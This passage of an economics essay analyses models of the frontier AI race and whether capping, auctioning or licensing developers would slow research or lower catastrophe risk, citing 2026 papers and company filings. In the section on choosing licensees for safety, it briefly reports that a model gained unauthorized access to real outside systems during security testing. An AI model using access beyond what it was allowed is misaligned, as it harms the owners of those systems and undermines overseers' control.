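In this model, disaster is least likely when nobody knows anyone's capability, so a regulator that publishes how the race stands can make it more dangerous. But the teams choose their safety level only once, so they can't slow down in response to a rival slowing down.

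### Later models of speed and risk

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) numerically models a race between frontier labs, from the first AI that can automate machine learning engineering to one that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab decides how much of its computing power to devote to making its models more capable. Arriving earlier improves its chance of winning a commercial prize, but a catastrophe at any lab wipes out the value of all the labs. Going slower leaves more time for safety research, to which every lab devotes a fixed 5 percent of its computing power.

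With five labs, each puts 95 percent of its computing into capability research, the most the model allows. The race takes 14.6 months, and the probability of catastrophe is 81 percent. With two labs, the research share is 11 percent, the race takes 27.7 months and the probability is 53 percent. The direction of the change is more informative than its size. The levels are illustrative, because Gan chose the settings so that the probability with three labs would be 75 percent, a figure from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group.

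A lab in this model weighs another month of delay against what it would lose by arriving later. It accepts the delay if the month reduces the industry's cumulative hazard by at least

Nr + κ(N − 1)π.

Here r is the monthly discount rate, κ is how strongly a month's lead improves the odds of winning, and π is the prize's share of the industry's value. A cumulative hazard of H means a probability of catastrophe of 1 − e^(−H). The required reduction is 0.05 with two labs and about 0.125 with five, so labs in a larger field turn down delays that labs in a smaller field would accept.

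The incentive that makes each survivor work harder in the lottery-form contest is also present here. Going from five labs to two makes a month's lead worth 56 percent more to each lab, the same increase as before. But each lab also has 56 percent more to lose from a catastrophe, because it is now more likely to win the prize. With Gan's numbers, the two changes cancel exactly. The labs slow down because each one's research now accounts for half of the industry's hazard instead of a fifth, so each takes more of the danger into account.

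That last step assumes that total hazard at a given pace is the same however many labs there are, so each of two labs must be two and a half times as dangerous as each of five. Gan also considers a version in which each lab has its own fixed hazard. The two remaining labs then go exactly as fast as they did when there were five. Cumulative hazard still falls by 60 percent because there are three fewer labs, and the probability of catastrophe drops from roughly 87 percent to roughly 55 percent. A cap at three would make each remaining lab faster, but the total risk would still be lower than with five.

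So a cap reduces the risk in both versions, but it slows the labs in only one. It also achieves much less than a speed limit that binds every lab. If the labs jointly chose a single research share, the race would take 69 months and the probability of catastrophe would be about 6 percent, regardless of the number of labs. Requiring three labs to spend 25 percent of their computing on safety would lower the probability from 75 to 54 percent, about as much as removing one of the three. The labs would undo part of the benefit by racing faster.

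*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) also finds that a more fragmented industry is more dangerous. In its model, firms divide limited resources between speed and safety, and when the same total is split among more firms, a larger share goes to speed. Beyond a critical number of firms, all of them race even though each expects artificial general intelligence to leave it worse off. Dziuda told UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where she works, that a firm would suffer from a catastrophe whether or not it joined the race, so it may as well try to win.

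The critical number also determines whether giving each firm more resources is a good idea. If there are fewer firms than this, extra resources make the result safer, because firms spend some of them on safety. If there are more, extra resources make the result more dangerous. Dziuda therefore suggests limiting the number of competitors and then supporting those that remain. A regulator following this advice would let the two remaining developers buy the excluded developers' chips, whereas in Gan's model an excluded lab's computing power disappears with it. Extra resources also bring the technology forward, whatever the number of firms, so a regulator who wanted both delay and safety would have to decide which mattered more.

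*Optimal Release Timing of AI Systems* (2026) similarly finds that each additional firm makes it more attractive to release a model before a rival does, and that firms release too early for society's good. But Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, find that competition can also lead a firm to hold back so that it can learn from a rival's experience with a risky technology. Too few firms then enter, and a cap would not fix that. In their model, premature release is more likely when firms rely on similar technology.

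Most of these models favour fewer developers, but they are not independent, because they share the assumptions that developers gain from being first and that haste is dangerous. They differ mainly in how firms respond. A regulator who doubts either assumption shouldn't be reassured by how many papers agree.

### Two developers can still race

Capping the field at two firms doesn't guarantee restraint. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study two firms that can speed up, slow down or pause at any moment. Their model includes a safety threshold that rises steadily, representing progress in alignment research and public preparedness. While the more advanced firm is above the threshold, a disaster could end both firms' profits.

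Both firms race if the hazard is low and pace themselves if it is high. Pacing means that once the firms are level with each other and with the threshold, they advance only as fast as safety does. At hazard levels in between, either outcome is an equilibrium, so the result depends on what each firm expects the other to do.

Suppose two firms care only about their own profits, which grow by 10 percent a year if both race and by 5 percent if both keep pace with safety. Suppose also that they face a constant annual chance of losing everything whenever they are ahead of the threshold. Racing adds five points of growth a year, so both firms do better by racing if that chance is below 5 percent. They would therefore race even at a 4 percent annual chance of disaster, which the public might find intolerable.

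Faster progress on safety and more patient firms make pacing easier to sustain. Secrecy makes it harder, because a firm that can hide its latest capabilities for a while can build a larger lead before its rival reacts. This contradicts the advice from Armstrong and colleagues' model, where ignorance was safest, because Fudenberg and Koh's firms can respond to what they see. Real developers make decisions repeatedly, so Fudenberg and Koh's case for transparency seems the better guide, at least if developers can react before the race is over.

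Experiments haven't settled how the number of players matters. In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) had AI models act as companies in a race with two to five players. In each round, a company advanced one step if it developed safely and one and a half if it didn't. The leader at the end won 100 points, but its chance of losing everything rose with the share of rounds it had played unsafely.

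Unsafe play didn't rise or fall steadily with the number of players, and the pattern varied across AI models. Some models could restate the rules but failed to track the score. The number of players also changed the payoffs. If everyone played safe, each company gained one point a round in a two-company game but lost 0.2 in a five-company game. Pham and colleagues call the work exploratory and don't claim to have measured the effect of adding a competitor. It is also uncertain whether language models behave like the companies that build them.

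### Which observations would tell the models apart

A developer's exit would help show which contest model fits, as long as it left for reasons that had little to do with the value of winning. The first evidence to check would be the remaining developers' financial accounts. If the field fell from five to two and those two kept about half the prize as rent, the lottery-form contest would be a good description. If they spent nearly all of it, the contest without a deadline would fit better, and a cap would be more likely to speed up frontier development.

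The share of AI models that developers train and then shelve would also be informative. When the number of developers falls from five to two, the share of attempts good enough to submit falls from 25 to 10 percent in the example without a deadline, but rises from 16 to 24 percent when each developer has two attempts. According to Ozdenoren and Erkurt, testing the model without a deadline requires no assumption about how quality is distributed. A regulator could therefore use training records and budgets, without having to decide how much better one AI system is than another. It could also check whether a developer that has an early success stops spending on that generation of AI models, as it would in the search models but not in the lottery-form contest.

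The most useful figure for judging safety would be the share of computing that the remaining labs spend on capability research. In the main version of Gan's model, this share falls sharply when the number of labs is cut from five to two, but it doesn't change in the version with a fixed hazard per lab. Records of serious incidents could help show which version is more realistic by revealing whether incidents become rarer when a lab closes and the others keep the same pace. Catastrophes are too rare to count, and minor incidents may have different causes.

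Regulators could learn something from how careful developers are, even if none of them left. If developers know one another's capabilities, Armstrong and colleagues' model predicts that the leader will take fewer precautions as its nearest rival catches up, and that another company arriving in fifth place will make no difference. If developers know only their own capability, it predicts that the weakest will be the least careful.

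Voluntary pauses could show whether developers can restrain one another, but they are easy to misread. In Fudenberg and Koh's pacing equilibrium, a firm that is behind keeps racing while the leader waits. A trailing rival that keeps racing during a pause may therefore be behaving as a cooperative firm would. Its behaviour after it catches up would show whether it is cooperating.

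## Where a licensing regime departs from the models

In the example with five AI developers, a cap removed three of them and left the prize at $20 billion. A real cap would probably change the prize. It would also apply in only one country, although AI is developed in several, and the companies would keep competing after the first one won. Some of these differences make a cap less likely to slow research, and others make it more likely.

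### A prize that customers pay

AI developers earn their prize from customers instead of a sponsor, and it has been growing very fast. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) reports that the combined annual revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic rose from $30 billion at the start of 2026 to $105 billion by August. Little of this revenue is profit so far. Anthropic made an operating loss of $693 million in the first half of the year, according to *Anthropic's S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (Nolan, 2026). The prize is mostly the profit that investors expect later.

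A cap could raise that profit, because a few sellers can usually charge more than many. In the lottery-form contest, total effort is 80 percent of the prize with five developers and 50 percent with two, so the prize would have to grow by 60 percent, from $20 billion to $32 billion, to keep total effort from falling.

Whether it would grow that much depends on how the companies compete for customers. McAfee uses a standard model in which each firm decides how much to sell and the price falls in a straight line as total sales rise. If production costs nothing, the combined profit of n equal firms is proportional to n/(n + 1)². This expression equals 5/36 for five firms and 2/9 for two, so going from five firms to two raises combined profit by exactly 60 percent. In such a market, the cap leaves total research unchanged.

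| Developers | Prize ($ billion) | Research per developer ($ billion) | Total research ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 20.0 | 3.2 | 16.0 |
| 4 | 23.0 | 4.3 | 17.3 |
| 3 | 27.0 | 6.0 | 18.0 |
| 2 | 32.0 | 8.0 | 16.0 |

A cap of three would increase total research by an eighth, but customers would pay higher prices. In this model, going from five sellers to two doubles the price and reduces sales by a fifth.

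In the contest without a deadline, developers spend the whole prize, so the same growth would raise total research spending from $20 billion to $32 billion. But if each developer has time for only two attempts at $1 billion each, two developers can spend at most $4 billion between them. However large the prize becomes, they can't match the $9.2 billion that five developers spent.

In the only forecast of this kind from a real licensing decision, admitting fewer firms lowers the total value. *License Auctions and Market Structure* (Hoppe, Jehiel and Moldovanu, 2004) cites an investment bank that valued a German licence for third-generation (3G) mobile telephony at €14.75 billion with six operators and €17.6 billion with four. Each licence is worth more with four operators, but the total falls from €88.5 billion to €70.4 billion, whereas McAfee's model would have predicted a rise of 31 percent.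 One bank's forecast for mobile telephony proves little about AI, but it is a reason not to take the 60 percent for granted.

If AI models were interchangeable and customers could switch freely, the prize might not grow. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) finds that price competition would then leave providers with no surplus, even if there were only two. In practice, customers build their systems around a particular model, which makes switching hard. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) finds that most firms mainly use one model, although more of them now try several.

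Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, also hold prices down. Demirer and colleagues report that they cost about 90 percent less than closed models of similar ability. In October 2026 Meta published an open-weight model with 816 billion parameters. Patience (2026) argued in *Patience on AI* that such models "don't need to win market share to set the price". A cap that left open-weight models on the market would enlarge the prize less than one that also stopped new open releases.

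A cap also removes the threat of new entry. In *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, a possible entrant gives customers a better alternative and so limits what existing developers can charge. In *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (2025), an established developer can keep a rival out with a low price, which it then has to maintain, or by being less open about its technology, which lets it charge as much as a monopolist. A developer protected by a cap could charge that much without the secrecy.

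Market growth could soon outweigh these effects. At the pace You and Bye describe, revenue grows by 60 percent about every three months. If the prize grew as fast, total research in the lottery-form contest would return to its old level about three months after the cap took effect, though it would still be lower than if all five developers had stayed.

### More than one winner

Several AI developers can make money at once. In *Demand for LLMs*, Fradkin (2025) found that many apps on a marketplace for large language models use more than one model, and that some new models mainly attract new users instead of taking them from rivals. Demirer and colleagues found that no single model dominates across uses.

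Sharing the market doesn't by itself change the results of the lottery-form contest. A company that does a fifth of the research can expect the same profit from a one in five chance of the whole prize as from receiving a fifth of it for certain. The incentive to do research weakens when a developer can count on some money however little research it does.

A small field makes it more likely that a developer will earn money without winning. Suppose there are two licensed developers, and the better one earns $14 billion and the other $6 billion. Both are sure of $6 billion, so they compete only for the remaining $8 billion. They spend a total of $4 billion on research, compared with $10 billion if the winner took all $20 billion. In a field of five, a developer that neglected its research could finish third or lower and earn nothing.

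Leppälä (2021), in *A Partially Exclusive Rent-Seeking Contest*, finds that total effort is highest when the expected number of winners is half the number of contestants. By this rule, five developers would do close to the most research if the market had room for two or three of them to succeed. If only two had licences, both could expect to succeed, so the rule implies less research. This is a point in favour of the cap for a regulator who wants less research.

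### Auctioning the licences

Fullerton and McAfee's case for two contestants depends on charging them to enter. A government could do this by auctioning two AI licences. Like Taylor's entry fee, the price of a licence shouldn't affect how much research is worth doing, provided the company that buys it still has enough money to do the research.

That condition failed in Germany. Hoppe and colleagues describe the country's 3G auction, which allowed four, five or six winners. Once six bidders remained, they could have ended the auction at a total of 63 billion marks. The four established operators instead kept bidding to try to force out the two newcomers. They gave up after the total had risen by 35 billion marks, and all six bidders won licences. By 2004 it was almost certain that the two newcomers had too little money left to build their networks, so the sale of six licences had produced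 about four competitors.

Established companies bid this way because a licence is worth more to them if it also keeps a competitor out. Suppose two licensed AI developers earn $10 billion each. A third would reduce that to $6 billion each and would itself earn $3 billion after start-up costs. If the government auctions one more licence, either of the two would gain by paying $3 billion to block the newcomer, but it would gain more if the other one paid. Hoppe and colleagues' formula implies that each makes a blocking bid 40 percent of the time, so the newcomer gets in 36 percent of the time. Auctioning two more licences instead of one can produce less competition, because each established developer can buy one and the newcomer may never get in.

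Limiting each company to one licence would prevent this, and so would reserving a licence for a newcomer. Britain reserved its largest 3G licence for a newcomer and gained a new operator. The Netherlands, which had five established operators, sold five licences without reserving any and gained no new operator.

Auctions may also fail to select the ablest companies, as with the entry auctions discussed earlier. Janssen and Karamychev's *Do Auctions Select Efficient Firms?* (2007) shows that when several firms will compete after the auction, each prefers weak rivals. If firms' costs tend to rise and fall together, an efficient firm infers that the other winners will be efficient too, so it may bid less than an inefficient one. In one of the paper's examples, the auction always selects the least efficient firms.

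AI developers buy similar chips and use similar methods, so their costs probably move together. But the result depends on firms not knowing how good their rivals are, and developers can test one another's released models. The ability to pay seems a bigger problem. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Anthropic had $131 billion on hand in October 2026. A start-up with a better idea could match a bid from Anthropic only if investors believed in the idea as much as its founders did.

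A small number of bidders may also avoid competing at all. Klemperer (2002) describes a German spectrum auction in which two companies each took half the blocks at the same low price after only two rounds. Each understood that if it bid on the other's half, the other would retaliate. Five developers couldn't divide two licences this evenly, but they might be able to divide up the licences if the government sold them for different kinds of AI.

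### Auctioning computing power instead

McAfee's analysis of auctions for productive inputs suggests an alternative in which a regulator limits the total computing power available for training frontier models and auctions the right to use it, much as governments auction pollution permits. This would control the amount of research more directly than limiting the number of companies.

One risk is that the largest developer would buy everything. McAfee shows that a monopolist would outbid small rivals for extra capacity, but that this changes when there are two or more large firms. If one large firm buys capacity to keep it from a small one, the other large firms benefit from the higher price without paying anything, so none of them wants to bear the whole cost.

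Suppose two large developers share the market with a small one whose chips can supply only a tenth of what customers would use if the service were free. In McAfee's model, the small developer would pay a third more for a little extra capacity than either large one would pay to stop it from getting that capacity. With only one large developer, the large one would outbid the small one by about an eighth.

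McAfee calls these "toy models". They cover small additions to firms' existing capacity and assume that the small firm can raise the money. Still, they suggest that auctioned computing rights wouldn't necessarily reduce the field to one or two companies.

### Choosing for safety

*Spectrum Auctions and Competition* treats efficiency, the value of the service to consumers minus the cost of providing it, as the regulator's main goal. An auction can serve that goal because a company that offers customers more for less can usually afford to bid more. But no bidder for an AI license has a comparable reason to consider the harm an AI accident would do to the public.

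Suppose a careless developer expects a profit of $12 billion and has a 2 percent chance of causing an accident that would cost the public $300 billion. A careful one expects $10 billion and has a 1 percent chance. After subtracting the expected harm, the careful developer is worth $7 billion to society and the careless one $6 billion, but the careless one would win the auction. Making developers liable for accidents would reverse the result if they could pay the full $300 billion. If each could pay at most $50 billion before going bankrupt, the careless one would win again.

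A regulator could ignore money and give the two licences to the developers with the best safety records. With only two places, developers would compete to be safer than their rivals, whereas a licence open to every company that meets a safety standard gives them no reason to exceed it.

The regulator would have difficulty judging the entries. Developers would concentrate on whatever it measured and might stop volunteering bad news. According to Nolan, Anthropic disclosed in its prospectus that a model had gained unauthorized access to real outside systems during security testing. If a regulator held such disclosures against applicants, a company that kept quiet would look safer than one that didn't. The regulator would need to inspect all applicants in the same way and not rely on what they chose to report.

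Awarding licences by lottery would require no judgment. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a lottery would even be safer than licensing the two ablest developers if developers know one another's capabilities. However, it works only if the winners keep their licences. The US Federal Communications Commission once gave away cellular licences by lottery, and McAfee notes that many later changed hands, often through mergers. AI licences would probably end up with the richest developers in the same way unless the government prohibited their sale.

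### Developers outside the country

In the contest models, a firm that the designer turns away does no research, but a national government cannot stop foreign developers from doing research. Suppose the prize is $20 billion, four of the five developers are American and one is foreign, and the United States caps its own at two. Three developers remain, so total effort falls from $16 billion to $13.3 billion, less than half the fall that a worldwide cap of two would produce. The foreign developer increases its research by 39 percent, and its chance of winning rises from one in five to one in three.

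This example assumes the developers are equal, which isn't true now. According to You and Bye, every dedicated developer other than OpenAI and Anthropic, including the Chinese ones and Mistral of France, had revenue below $1 billion a year at the latest count. But developers that give their models away can be more capable than their revenue suggests. If a cap raised American prices, some customers would switch to foreign or open-weight models, which would help pay for the research the cap was supposed to reduce.

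The United States could exclude foreign AI services from its market. It would have more trouble removing open weights that people had already downloaded, and neither measure would stop foreign companies from selling elsewhere. A cap meant to prevent catastrophic accidents might therefore move some of the riskiest research to countries where US inspectors couldn't go. An international cap would avoid this problem if governments could agree on how to divide the licenses.

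### What refused developers would do

A developer refused a licence could move abroad, although its staff could leave much faster than its data centres. It could also sell itself to a licensed company. In the lottery-form contest, where each attempt costs the same, two firms that merge do no more research than one of them would alone. In practice, though, the buyer would gain the developer's researchers, chips and ideas.

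Supplying the licensed companies might be easier still. InterCapital's *Meet the Father of Claude* reports that Anthropic agreed to pay SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI, $1.25 billion a month until May 2029 to use its Colossus computing clusters. Either company can end the contract with 90 days' notice. Google already profits from Anthropic's success too. Nearly half of Anthropic's revenue comes through cloud marketplaces run by Amazon, Google and Microsoft, all of which compete with it.

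If SpaceX or Google lost the right to develop frontier models, it could rent its chips to the companies that kept that right, and they could then develop models faster. Gan's model leaves out this possibility. A cap on the number of companies might therefore do little to slow AI unless the government also limited computing power.

Existing contracts would also delay any effect. Anthropic's purchase commitments and leases came to $900.9 billion in autumn 2026, nearly all for computing, and some require payment even for unused capacity, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026). A licensed developer that had already paid for its chips would have little reason to leave them idle, and a developer with similar contracts that was refused a license would be eager to rent out its capacity.

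### A contest with no last day

Unlike a contestant in a research tournament, an AI developer that falls behind can try again with its next model. Demirer and colleagues found frequent turnover among the leading models and their creators. In August 2026, Axios' *Anthropic's revenue run rate reportedly surpasses $65 billion pre-IPO* reported that Anthropic had passed OpenAI in revenue. Anthropic lost ground over the summer, as Mowshowitz describes, but was still ahead in November, at $81 billion a year to OpenAI's roughly $70 billion, according to Parekh's *AI* (2026). The actual gap is smaller, because Anthropic counts the full price of sales through cloud platforms and OpenAI counts only its share.

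This makes a shortlist riskier than it is in a one-off contest. A defence ministry that turns away the wrong engine maker may get a worse engine, but it can invite that firm to the next contest. A regulator that had licensed only the two leading AI developers in 2024 might have excluded Anthropic, which started that year far behind OpenAI. Such a mistake would matter less if leads were becoming permanent. Better AI brings in revenue, which pays for more computing and so for better AI (You and Bye). A cap would strengthen this cycle for the licensed companies and end it for the others.

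Developers also learn from each other, whereas Taylor's firms can't see each other's designs. Rivals see from each new model what is possible, and researchers who change jobs take their knowledge with them. Suppose five developers each find four useful methods a year, with no overlap, and each rival learns half of them. Every developer then has 12 new methods, four of its own and eight from the others. If only two developers remained and each did 56 percent more research, as in the lottery-form contest with a fixed prize, each would have about nine. A cap can therefore also slow progress by reducing what developers learn from each other. But if the prize also grew by 60 percent, each would do two and a half times as much research as when there were five, and would have 15 new methods.

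### Would two protected companies relax?

Companies that compete in round after round can also learn to hold down their spending. In a single lottery-form contest for $20 billion, two developers spend $5 billion each and make a profit of $5 billion each. If both spent only $1 billion, they would make $9 billion each. Either could cheat by spending about $3.5 billion and make $12 billion in that round, but both would then go back to making $5 billion a round. Restraint is worthwhile if each developer values a dollar of profit in the next round at 43 cents or more in this one. With five developers who all cut their spending by the same 80 percent, the threshold is 66 cents.

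Two contestants can tacitly agree to do less research more easily than a larger group can, just as a price cartel is easier to sustain between two firms, and closing entry keeps out newcomers who might break the agreement. A sponsor would consider this a serious defect because it would get less research for its money. A regulator who wanted slower progress might welcome it, as long as the companies didn't also cut back on safety.

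There is some evidence that two companies wouldn't reduce their efforts. OpenAI and Anthropic already take most of the revenue from frontier models, and neither shows signs of easing off. In Mowshowitz's reading of its prospectus, Anthropic says that it will lose to its rivals unless it automates its own research, and that it won't slow down alone. But both companies still compete with Google and Meta, and new companies can enter, so their behaviour doesn't show what they would do if the law kept others out.

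Theory doesn't settle how strong an incentive even a single licensed developer would have to improve its systems. Unlike a lone firm in a tournament, an AI monopolist would still have to persuade people to buy. *Power Couple?* (2026) models AI developers that choose how capable to make their systems and then set prices. It finds that competition can make revenue grow more slowly as capability increases, so a monopolist might gain more than a competing developer from each improvement.

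Licences that expire would preserve some of the competitive pressure. Britain's telephone duopoly lasted only seven years, and AI licences might need to be much shorter, because the leading company can change within a year. If renewal depended on a developer's safety record, a licence holder would have a reason to stay careful. But expiring licences would work only if a developer that was refused one could keep its research team together while it waited for a place, perhaps by training models just below the licensing threshold.
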